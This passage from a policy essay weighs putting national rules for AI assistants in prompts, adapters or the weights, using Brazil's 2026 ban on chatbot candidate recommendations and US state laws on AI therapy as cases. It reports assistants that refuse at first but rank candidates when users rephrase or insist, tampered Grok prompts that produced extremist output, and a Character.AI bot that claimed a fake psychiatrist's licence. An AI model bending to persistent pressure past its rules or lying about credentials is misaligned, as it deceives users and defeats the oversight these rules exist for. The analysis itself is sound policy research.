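For national rules, it matters more whether a policy can be turned off completely and without affecting the others. The researchers turned off pairs of policies, a case not in the training data, and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned each policy. With misinformation and privacy off, the larger model's mentions of the misinformation policy fell from 266 to 61 and its mentions of the privacy policy from 172 to 81. Mentions of the sexual content policy, which was still on, went from 97 to 100. But with privacy and sexual content off, mentions of the misinformation policy rose from 266 to 359, although that policy was still on. A model can also mention a policy without obeying it, so these counts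 only partly measure compliance.

Switching off a policy left the original model's earlier training in place. With the violence policy off, the model still gave mostly safe answers, because that training already made it refuse. Detaching an adapter removes only what the adapter added, so if a developer had trained a candidate ban into the base model, detaching a Brazilian adapter would not remove the ban.

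Pathmanathan and Huang mention a user's location as one reason why policies might differ, but they tested no country's law. The closest they came was an intellectual property policy that allows a "fair-use excerpt", an idea from American copyright law. They also tested the generator only on new combinations of the same eight policies, not on a policy absent from its training. When a parliament passes a new law, the developer would probably have to train the generator again.

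Late fine-tuning counts as a revisable layer as long as the developer can remove it without affecting anything else. It stops being revisable once the developer merges it into the main weights and continues training, because going back to the old copy would lose the later improvements. An adapter also works only with the weights it was trained on. If the provider replaces its model every four months, it has to remake and retest every national adapter each time. A paragraph in a system prompt also needs retesting, but it can move to the new model unchanged.

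### Showing which rule applied, and who changed it

Suppose a Brazilian regulator asks in November about an answer that a voter in Recife received at 10.40 pm on 3 October. If the rule was in the system prompt, the provider can look up the text the model received, when someone added it, who approved it, and which country the service assigned to the voter. If the rule was in the weights, the provider can name the model and perhaps describe the training data, but nobody can point to the rule itself.

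Asking the model does not fill this gap, because models often break the rules they state, as Mittal found. All four models in that audit described the same type of rule, such as an absolute refusal or a refusal with exceptions, in only 5 of 45 categories of harm. That result is less secure because one of the four models also sorted the stated rules into types. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of a set of clearly harmful requests but only 23% of reworded versions. It would be hard to convince a court that a model had followed a rule if its behaviour changed this much with the wording.

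In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives a related reason for writing down its general rules. It argues that published rules limit change because anyone who wants a change has to make it openly. Its release notes list updates to the Model Spec on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026, each with a summary of what changed.

These updates also show that a developer can keep a record of rules it trains in. It can date each version of the model, save the training data and publish the rule it was aiming for. This is a serious objection, because the need for a record then no longer settles whether a rule should be trained in. But the record would contain only what the developer intended. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong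 reasons.

Records from an outside layer also have gaps, because they show that the model received the instruction but not whether it obeyed. To find out, the provider would need to save the answer too, but saving voters' political questions with their locations creates a sensitive dataset. The provider could instead record only the rule version, the country and the result of the check on the reply, though a regulator might then have to trust that check.

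### Whether an outside layer is good enough

Prompts and classifiers make mistakes, and in Brazilian tests assistants ranked candidates despite the ban. Whether a layer is good enough depends on the provider's alternatives. If an assistant followed a prompt containing Brazil's ban 84.6% of the time, the average in McCauley and colleagues' tests, and 300 users a day asked for a recommendation, it would fail to follow the prompt about 46 times a day, or roughly 10,000 times in the 216 days before the vote.

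Suppose that a trained rule never failed but took 126 days to arrive, the time between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. The assistant would break the law 300 times a day until then, or 37,800 times. The trained rule would do better than the prompt only if it arrived within 33 days (15.4% of 216). A provider could also combine methods, starting with the prompt, which is most valuable in the weeks when nothing else is available. It could then add late fine-tuning when that was ready, or check replies with a classifier.

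The model must also follow the prompt, and general skill at following instructions may not be enough for that. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues removed the safety training from GPT-4o. Its score on a general test of following instructions barely changed, from 9.03 to 8.98, but it still followed written safety settings poorly. Training models specifically to obey such settings worked better, which fits the argument.

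Weights that anyone can download come without the provider's prompts, classifiers or regional settings. OpenAI released two models this way in August 2025 for teams to run on their own equipment. A provider can recommend a system prompt but can't make anyone use it. A rule trained into the weights would stay with them when they are downloaded, but it would also affect users in countries where the law doesn't apply. The rule might not last either, since Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of further training, even on harmless data, weakened a model's refusals. For these models, only the operator can add a local rule and keep it in place, which leaves a gap if the law puts the duty on the provider.

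### What is easy to change is easy to change badly

The main objection to keeping these rules out of the deep training is that one employee with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and the new text reaches every user within hours. The clearest examples come from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval, and the company removed it.

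On 14 May 2025 Grok began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. In a statement on X, xAI said that at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's process for reviewing prompt changes.

In July Grok had another fault, with a different cause. It praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said in its apology that late on 7 July it had updated code that ran before the model, and that the update added old instructions to the prompt. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which it did even when the posts were extremist. The fault lasted 16 hours, and the company said the language model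 itself was not the cause.

None of these changes concerned a law, but a national rule in a prompt could go wrong in all three ways. Someone could widen Brazil's ban to cover criticism of a candidate, or an old version could return after a court had struck it down. Mistakes in settings can also be much harder for users to notice than Grok's, as with the reasoning-time setting that OpenAI accidentally lowered and restored 25 days later, in February 2026. A slightly overbroad legal rule could last just as long.

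The usual reply is that a company can keep the ability to change rules quickly and control who uses it through review, logs and publication. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, promised checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

What happened in July showed how these measures can fall short. Reviewing edits to the prompt doesn't help if other code can add text to it later. A useful log would record the complete text that reached the model, and an automatic check could compare it with the approved version. If the approved prompt had been published, readers would still have learned little about instructions the system added by mistake, so publication needs the same check.

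Publishing the rules is still the measure most likely to catch a change that the company's own managers want. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to make its models deliberately less objective. Outsiders can test this promise much more easily if they can read those messages. For a legal rule, the published version should name the law, the country and the end date, so that a lawyer in Brazil, for example, can notice when the rule goes further than the law.

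Review takes time, but a court order can take effect the same day. A provider could let two people approve an urgent rule within an hour and have the rule expire after three days unless a lawyer confirms it. Before any change goes live, the provider could also automatically test the model on prepared questions, some that the rule should block and some that it shouldn't. Such a test would probably have caught the May change to Grok, which affected answers about unrelated subjects.

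Training a rule into the weights would slow careless changes but not prevent them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, changed the weights and still passed the company's reviews and reached the public. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a deliberate change in the weights, because they would have no text to read.

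## Election rules: Brazil's 2026 ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's ban on recommending candidates is a practical test of the argument. AI companies had seven months between the court's approval of the ban and the first round of voting, more than enough time to edit a prompt or add a classifier. In that time, several groups asked the companies' assistants whom to vote for.

### What the court banned

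The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) put the ban in article 28, paragraph 1-C, of its rules on election advertising. Companies' assistants may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions, even when the user asks. They also may not express opinions or an electoral preference, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly. The rules also include a clause on sexual images of candidates and another that forbids election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

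The ban also covers disfavouring candidates, so an assistant that declined to choose a candidate but called one of them unfit could break it. So could one that answered questions about some candidates and not others, even if the cause was a careless filter. Folhapress' *Nova regra do TSE proíbe ChatGPT de privilegiar candidatos* (2026) reports that during São Paulo's 2024 mayoral race, Google's Gemini would not answer "who is Guilherme Boulos" or "who is Tabata Amaral", but gave plenty of information about four of their rivals. Google was generally restricting Gemini's election answers that year, so the most likely cause is a filter that blocked some names and missed others.

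In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcomed the ban on behalf of three Brazilian civil-society groups. They argue that an assistant's mistakes about candidates are hard to catch because each voter receives a personalised answer that nobody else sees. They cite a 2025 survey that found 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

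The separate ban on new AI-made content showing candidates or public figures runs from 72 hours before voting ends to 24 hours after. If there is a runoff on 25 October, it would apply from 22 to 26 October. Nunes Marques, who drafted the rules, said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election. Boselli and colleagues have reservations about the length of this window, among other points. In disputes over AI-made content, if proving the manipulation would be too difficult for the complainant, a judge may also require the publisher to show how they used AI and that the information is true.

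### When the ban started and whether it ends

The court approved the resolution on 2 March 2026, and article 2 puts it into force on the day of publication. Folhapress reported that the court would publish it by 5 March, the legal deadline for the court to issue rules for that year's election. Nothing in the resolution delays it, although BBC News Brasil dates the rule to April. Providers therefore had only a few days to comply.

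The ban on recommendations has no end date. Resolution 23.755 amends a standing resolution from 2019, which the court also revised in 2021 and 2024, so as worded the ban continues after the October vote until the court changes it. It could be read more narrowly, because Nunes Marques presented the amendments as rules for the 2026 general elections, and after voting ends there are no candidates left to recommend. But the ban also covers parties, which exist between elections.

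A provider that programmed its rule to expire after the runoff would be relying on an interpretation of the ban. Keeping the rule until a lawyer reviews it on a set date would be safer. The window for AI-made content needs no such review because it ends 24 hours after each vote.

### The compliance plans

For most of the time before the vote, companies did not have to explain how they were obeying the ban. Article 125-B of the amended rules requires them to file a compliance plan with measures for each duty, measurable indicators, deadlines and expected results. It left the details to the court's president, and TSE (2026) published them in Ordinance 463 on 30 July, 66 days before the first round.

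The ordinance applies to providers with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, counting other services in the same corporate group, and it gave them 17 days, until 16 August, to file a plan. The court can ask smaller providers for a simplified plan. Services that mainly carry content under editorial control don't have to file one. A newspaper with its own chatbot would probably be exempt from filing, but the ban would still apply to it.

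Companies may choose their own technical means, so a prompt, a classifier, a regional block or further training could all be acceptable. But they must give the court enough information to check the measures independently. A company's own declaration is not sufficient proof, and generic commitments and abstract descriptions of internal policy don't count. A company that changes its product in a way that materially affects its safeguards must update the plan and tell the court within 48 hours. These requirements favour the policy layer because its rules are easier to document, but companies don't have to use it.

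For chatbots, the plan has to describe safeguards against favouring candidates, defences against users who try to get round them, and a schedule of stress tests before and during the election period. For the days around the vote, it has to describe both an automatic trigger for the restrictions and controls to prevent gaps caused by differences in location, system clock or interface. It also needs a backup procedure with a maximum time for switching things off by hand.

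The penalties are modest. If a company files nothing, the court gives it five working days, names it publicly, may demand the information directly and bars it from the registration that covers paid election promotion. That bar would matter little to a company that sells no election advertising. The resolution sets no direct penalty for recommending a candidate. Diogo Rais, an election lawyer, said in AFP's *Chatbots de IA geram preocupação de influência antes das eleições brasileiras* (2026) that the court could impose a daily fine, but the amounts aren't fixed in advance and companies could challenge them.

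### Seven assistants before and after the ban

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, tested the same seven assistants in March and May 2026. Its researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier chats could not affect the answers. They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, who would make the best president or the best governor in each of five states, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. Finally, they asked whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable. Both rounds covered the same themes, with some changes to the questions.

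The institute gives only percentages, so the counts below are inferred from them. The May figures appear to be based on 11 answers per assistant, because one of that month's 12 questions, about voting machines, doesn't call for a ranking.

| Assistant | Answers with a ranking, March | Answers with a ranking, May | Counts that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 0 of 11, then 11 of 11 |
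| Claude | 17% | 55% | 2 of 12, then 6 of 11 |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 9 of 11, then 10 of 11 |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 10 of 11 both times |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 11 of 11, then 10 of 11 |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 11 of 11, then 9 of 11 |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 8 of 11, then 4 of 11 |
| Average | 66% | 78% | |

Correio Braziliense's *Pesquisa mostra que ferramentas de IA recomendam candidatos* (2026) reported that AI tools were recommending candidates more often despite the ban. The average did rise, but only because of Meta AI. The average for the other six tools fell slightly, from 77% to 74%.

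In March, Meta AI systematically blocked election questions and was the only one of the seven assistants that ranked no candidates. In early April Meta replaced its Llama model with a new one, Muse Spark, and by May every answer ranked candidates in lists and tables and included sections on what people were posting about them on social media. The institute suggests that the new model may explain the change. If the block was part of the Llama model's training, replacing the model would have removed it. If it was a separate filter, Meta either left it out of the new product by mistake or chose to drop it. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, but a routine test at launch would have caught the change.

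Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is a single answer. DeepSeek's fall looks more substantial, but suppose its behaviour had not changed and 12 of its 22 answers across the two rounds simply happened to contain a ranking. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 and 4 would be

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{8}\binom{11}{4}+\binom{11}{9}\binom{11}{3}+\binom{11}{10}\binom{11}{2}+\binom{11}{11}\binom{11}{1}}{\binom{22}{12}} \approx 0.20$$

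Chance alone would produce a change that large about 20% of the time, and one as large as Claude's about 9% of the time. Only Meta AI's change is far too large to be explained by chance. Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because five of the questions are the same question about different states and the answers to them are probably alike.

The two rounds may also not be a clean comparison of before and after the ban. The institute says it ran the first round in March, before the resolution took effect, which leaves only the first few days of the month. If it collected any of those answers later, the March figures partly describe assistants that the ban already covered.

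### What counts as a ranking

The institute's figures depend on its strict reading of the ban, under which any ranking is a breach. If they are based on 11 answers, Meta AI's 100% includes its reply to "Who are the candidates for president?", a question nobody can answer without some kind of list.

Asked in May who the best candidate for president was, Claude said it would not be appropriate for it to choose, then summarised the polls, starting with President Lula in first place, and offered to compare the candidates' proposals. Asked the same month who would be best on crime, Grok made a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence. Claude's ordered list from the polls could count as a ranking on the strict reading, but only Grok's answer told the voter whom to prefer. The 78% is therefore better understood as the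 share of answers that put candidates in some order than as the share that gave voting advice.

Some cases fall in between. When a user asked who was best for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity answered with who was ahead. It said the strongest name was Tarcísio de Freitas, citing polls and an 82.5% probability on a prediction market. For the presidential race, it used Polymarket, a foreign site where people bet on events, although in April Brazil's monetary authorities had banned trading in election contracts.

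The strict reading is defensible, because "prioritise" and "indirectly" are broad words. An assistant could satisfy even that reading by listing every registered candidate in alphabetical order, which requires only a one-sentence instruction in its prompt. But the assistants rarely mentioned candidates with low poll numbers, and leaving them out is arguably a clearer case of prioritising than the order of the names.

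### Other tests, and the court's own verdict

AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini a similar question a few weeks after the rules came out, and all three ranked the candidates. ChatGPT ranked de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the best "technically", although de Freitas had already ruled out running for president. Lula came between second and fifth on the lists. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main opponent in the polls, came last or did not appear.

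ChatGPT and Gemini did better when BBC News Brasil tested the same three assistants in May. Its journalists asked each assistant three questions repeatedly, without any chat history. When they demanded a single name and no comment, ChatGPT and Gemini refused, while Grok named de Freitas or Bolsonaro and at least once answered "none". When they asked for a ranking from best to worst, only Grok ever gave one, and it refused most of the time.

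This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that ChatGPT and Gemini ranked candidates in about ten answers out of eleven. The definition probably explains part of the gap, since the institute counts a neutral overview with the poll leaders at the top as a ranking, even though it doesn't name a favourite. The wording of the request also matters, because a blunt demand for one name is the easiest kind for an assistant to recognise and decline.

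The BBC journalists then pushed harder, for example by asking the assistants to imagine they were a person who had to vote that day. ChatGPT resisted best. Gemini did not choose a candidate, but it gave several politicians flattering labels, such as "technical manager" for de Freitas. Grok sometimes preferred Flávio Bolsonaro to Lula. Caio Vieira Machado, a lawyer and researcher at Harvard, told the BBC that companies may give the model a list of candidates it must not recommend, and that a voter could then still get a recommendation by asking about parties. Brazil's ban also covers parties, so a filter of that kind would not comply with it.

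In August, Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* on a study by the organisation Eko, which found that assistants gave false information and personalised answers, and that some even suggested candidates. The newspaper's own test found differences between the services.

The court's staff were much more favourable. Their unit for countering disinformation told election prosecutors on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The Brazilian Report contrasted this with a new study of eight chatbots, which it published on 27 September, a week before the vote. It reported that the chatbots refuse to pick a candidate but then do so if the user finds the right prompt.

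Both descriptions could be accurate. A chatbot will often politely refuse to answer "Who should I vote for?" at first, but may name a candidate if the user rephrases or insists. The BBC saw the same pattern in May. The ban still applies when users ask again, so a test that stops at the first refusal can miss violations.

### The Netherlands and the American midterms

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers and then warned the public against using them that way. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) describes two rounds of tests. For the October 2025 parliamentary election, popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and left out the middle ground, which made Dutch politics look much more polarised than it is. For the March 2026 municipal elections, they recommended local parties significantly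 less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about them.

The Dutch results help assess whether a ban is wise, but not whether companies obeyed it. They suggest that an assistant can be politically neutral in tone and still give bad advice, because it has more information about some parties than others. Instructing it to be fair can't fix that. A database of party positions might help, although small local parties often publish little.

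Erikson nevertheless thinks Brazil went too far. Conventional voting guides mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics, while a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions at any hour without judging them. Erikson would allow the advice, require clear labels on political advertising, and have independent auditors check each company's policies and the quality of its answers. Brazil's ordinance also lets the court order technical audits, so the disagreement is over whether an audited assistant should be allowed to give advice at all. The answer depends on how accurate the advice can become, and the Dutch tests are not encouraging.

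No ban like Brazil's applied to the American midterms of November 2026, so the companies could choose their own rules. Prem and Kshirsagar traced how those rules had changed since the 2024 presidential election.

| Provider | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Focused on preventing deepfakes; sent voters to a site backed by state election officials | Answers with voting information from Democracy Works and live counts from the Associated Press |
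| Anthropic | Banned election interference and misinformation; sent voters to Democracy Works | Adds measures against bias, tests of its safeguards, and web searches for live results |
| Google | Generally restricted Gemini's election answers | Allows them, with results from the Associated Press |
| Meta | Not covered | No election policy for its assistant |
| xAI | Grok began adding a link to a voting site | No AI election policy |
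| Microsoft | Not covered | No separate election policy for its assistant, Copilot |

Google's change is the clearest example of a rule that loosened without a change in the law. If the company had trained the 2024 restriction into the model, it would have had to train it out. Prem and Kshirsagar suggest that companies may feel more comfortable answering because they think they now know how to keep answers neutral.

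McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the US midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In most of the United States such an answer is a quality problem, but in Brazil the same answer can break the court's rules.

### Why a quick layer didn't produce quick compliance

The ban had been in force for about eleven weeks when the institute ran its second round on 20 and 21 May, and the assistants were still ranking candidates. The time needed to change a layer can't explain this, because OpenAI had once edited ChatGPT's system prompt overnight.

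The companies may not have added a rule for Brazil. OpenAI told both AFP and the BBC that ChatGPT is trained not to favour candidates. Google said that Gemini's answers depend on the user's prompt and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. OpenAI also told the BBC that it was in close dialogue with the electoral court, but neither company mentioned a rule for users in Brazil. Training a model to avoid favouritism everywhere is sensible, but Brazil also forbids ranking candidates by criteria that the user chose. A model that refused to name a favourite would still break the Brazilian rule if it produced such a ranking. A company that relied on its worldwide training would also have had little reason to hurry, because there was no fixed fine and no compliance plan was due until August.

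The companies may also have read the ban more narrowly than the institute did. If a neutral list with poll numbers is lawful, then ChatGPT and Claude were mostly complying in May, and only answers like Grok's were breaches. No court had ruled on the point, so a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised it to keep allowing such lists.

The companies may also have changed something that didn't work. Gemini's results hint at this. The share of its answers that pointed users to official sources, such as the electoral court, rose from 8% in March to 58% in May, which is unlikely to be chance, but its ranking rate stayed at 91%. Whether or not Google changed anything, Gemini was still ranking the candidates and adding a referral to the court's website at the end.

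To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same questions about Brazil's election from São Paulo and Lisbon, on the same day and with new accounts. If an assistant ranked candidates in ten of eleven answers in both cities, it would have no working rule for Brazil. If it ranked them in two answers in São Paulo and ten in Lisbon, it would have a rule that mostly worked. The institute, AFP and the BBC tested only whether the answers were acceptable in Brazil, so their results can't distinguish a missing rule from one that failed.

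The case therefore supports only part of the argument for keeping such rules in the policy layer. The law changed quickly, on a date that no AI company chose, and companies had tools they could have used to adapt within days. But being able to change a layer quickly does not mean that anyone changed it, and the tests from April to September give little sign that whatever the companies did was enough.

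Better evidence could come from the companies. In its ordinance, the TSE requires each of them to report by 19 December 2026 on how it carried out its plan, including the final result for every measure and any technical failures. The public version must include at least an overall indicator of results, but the detailed stress-test results stay confidential, so even after December outsiders will have to test an assistant themselves to learn how often it gives in to a persistent voter. *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) argued in August that the rule already existed and that Brazil lacked public tests of whether chatbots obey it.

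## Medical and legal advice: rules tied to licences and places

Laws on medical and legal advice mostly restrict who may give the advice, whereas Brazil's ban on recommending candidates applies to companies that offer AI assistants, whatever they call their products. A state or country licenses doctors, lawyers and therapists to practise in its territory and punishes people who practise without a licence. Anyone may publish a book about depression, but treating one patient's depression usually requires a licence from the place where the patient is.

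In the function $f(q, p, d, r)$, the legal label on an answer therefore depends heavily on $r$, the role of the service. If a general assistant, a therapy app and a hospital's chatbot answered the same question about panic attacks in Chicago on the same day, Illinois law could treat their answers differently. A rule that blocked the whole topic would ignore this difference.

It also matters whether advice is tailored to one person. "Stopping some antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms" is information for anyone, while "Halve your dose on Monday" is a decision about one person's treatment. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's guide for telehealth companies, draws a similar line between tools for scheduling or neutral education, which carry less legal risk, and tools that ask about symptoms, interpret the replies and recommend a treatment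 for that patient. This may discourage developers from letting a chatbot ask about age, dose and symptoms, because those questions can make its information safer but also move it closer to practising medicine.

### State laws on AI therapy

Most of the AI-specific licensing rules in American states concern therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation,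 depending partly on the degree of harm. People who turn to a chatbot for help face no penalty, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*.

It is unclear how the Act applies to a general assistant. The Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, which might cover comforting a grieving user. But it exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. A company could argue that its assistant is such a resource, and a regulator could reply that a conversation adapted to one person's grief falls outside the exemption.

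The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) depends more on how a company designs and describes its system. Companies may not offer people in Nevada a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. They also may not claim, or knowingly program the system to claim, that it can provide such care or that it is a therapist. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. An operator's system prompt could therefore be evidence of a breach. An operator that writes "You are Dr Lee, a trauma therapist" has probably programmed the system to provide therapy, while a general assistant that answers the same user without that line probably hasn't been programmed for it.

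More states followed in 2026. Tennessee's law is less than a page long, according to LexBlog (2026), but it allows private lawsuits. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that on 13 April Maine enacted a ban similar to Illinois's, and the law firm Orrick lists the next day as its effective date. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats a violation as a breach of consumer protection law, so the attorney general and private parties can sue.

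Other states focus on what a system claims to be. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) covers an AI system's advertising, interface and outputs. California extended its bans on misleading professional titles to AI developers and deployers, as Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a narrower rule for chatbots in Nebraska.

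| State | Who must comply | What the law forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Anyone who operates or provides an AI system | Offering a system specifically programmed to give mental health care, or claiming that a system can give it | 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois | Any individual, corporation or entity | Offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | 1 August 2025 |
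| California | Developers and deployers | Using terms that misleadingly imply a health care licence | 1 January 2026 |
| Maine | Any person | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it | 14 April 2026 |
| Vermont | Corporations and other entities | Offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | 17 June 2026 |
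| Tennessee | Developers and deployers | Telling the public that a system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado | Any person | Implying that an AI's output comes from, or is equivalent to, a licensed psychotherapist's service, or that a therapist's confidentiality protects the user's data | 12 August 2026 |
| Nebraska | Providers of chatbots | Presenting a chatbot as designed to provide professional mental health care | 2027 |

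Illinois, Maine and Vermont ban unlicensed AI therapy services, while Tennessee and Colorado ban companies from making certain claims about such services. Summaries often miss this difference. Holland & Knight lists Colorado and Tennessee among the states that banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes Colorado's law the same way. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) notes that Colorado does not ban companies from offering these chatbots, and the enacted text supports this. The law's limits on treatment apply to therapists, and its rules for everyone else concern wording. A developer that based its Colorado rule on one of these summaries would therefore block a lawful service.

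These rules are still changing. On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. He called it too broad, and its author plans to reintroduce it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. These laws commonly ban misrepresenting licensed services.

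Fewer AI-specific rules cover legal advice than medical advice. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would add one by barring chatbots from giving "substantive" answers, in law as well as medicine, that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave them. Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026) explains that the duty would fall on companies that own, operate or deploy the chatbot, not on developers that only license the technology to them. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) adds that telling users they are talking to an AI would not remove the operator's liability. In May the bill still had to pass both chambers, and a similar bill in Virginia had failed to get out of committee.

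### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

A state can act against a chatbot without passing a new law. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, for the unauthorised practice of medicine. According to the complaint, a chatbot named Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight call it the first such action by a state medical board. The company replies that its characters are fictional and its platform carries disclaimers.

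The test of repeal has a clear result for most of Emilie's alleged conduct. A chatbot that tells a worried user it has a medical licence is deceiving that user, and still would be if Pennsylvania repealed its licensing law. Developers can therefore train models to be honest about credentials everywhere, and use an output classifier as a second check.

Fiction is a harder case, because a user writing a play may want the assistant to speak as a psychiatrist, and nobody is deceived. But Holland & Knight warn that in many states using a protected title may be enough for a violation, so the same scene could carry different legal risks in different states. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes state rules under which each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so signing 40 messages with such a title in character could count as 40 violations.

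### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, updated in October 2025, forbid customers from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users on X concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Tom's Guide corrected them in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, and the law firm Baker Donelson also found, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, that the tools would keep working as before.

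The new clause is a contract term and did not change the system that produces answers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes it as a way to shift responsibility to users. The clause could help OpenAI in a dispute with a customer, but it does not make an answer in Illinois differ from one in Utah.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the model to provide information without giving regulated advice, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI placed this guideline at the developer level, so an operator can change it but a user can't. This suits licensing law because the operator knows whether a licensed person supervises the service.

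OpenAI blocked ChatGPT Health, a feature that connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records and fitness apps, in some regions. In January 2026, it limited early access to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Notebookcheck (2026) reported that the feature opened to all adults in the United States on 23 July and stayed blocked in those European countries.

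Licensing probably wasn't the main reason for the block. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributes it to local regulations that require extra compliance work. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* points to the EU's strict rules on health data and its medical device rules, which could apply if the software had a medical purpose. The block covers only the feature, so someone in Berlin can't connect their records to ChatGPT but can still ask it about a drug.

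### One question in three places

Suppose a user writes, "I've taken sertraline for eight months and I feel flat. Should I just stop?" Suddenly stopping sertraline, a common antidepressant, can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability, and the depression may return. A prescriber can usually plan a gradual reduction. These facts, and a crisis line if the user mentions suicide, don't depend on a licence and should be in every version of the answer.

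In Illinois, a general assistant can explain how the drug works and help the user prepare questions for the prescriber. That looks like public education, which the therapy Act exempts. The assistant should not write a dose-reduction schedule for this user, because that would be medical treatment, which has its own licensing law.

Suppose the user is in Colorado and asks a wellness app that tracks mood. The state exempts such tools from its psychotherapy rules if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The app can give the same information with that notice, but to keep the exemption it can't plan the reduction either. It should also answer carefully if the user asks whether the conversation is private, since Colorado law bars AI services outside the exemption from promising a therapist's confidentiality.

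Utah allows mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI. In March 2026 the state also made a one-year agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot can authorise refills of psychiatric medication while the state waives some licensing rules. The agreement covers refills, so the chatbot may be able to renew a user's prescription, but a request to come off the drug would presumably still go to a clinician. ChatGPT could not offer the same user a refill, because OpenAI is not part of the agreement.

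| Part of the answer | General assistant, Illinois | Wellness app, Colorado | Legion Health, Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop suddenly, and why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis line if the user mentions suicide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for reducing the dose | No | No | Through a clinician |
| Refill of the prescription | No | No | Yes, during the pilot |
| Notice | None under the therapy Act | Not a substitute for clinical care | The user is talking to an AI |

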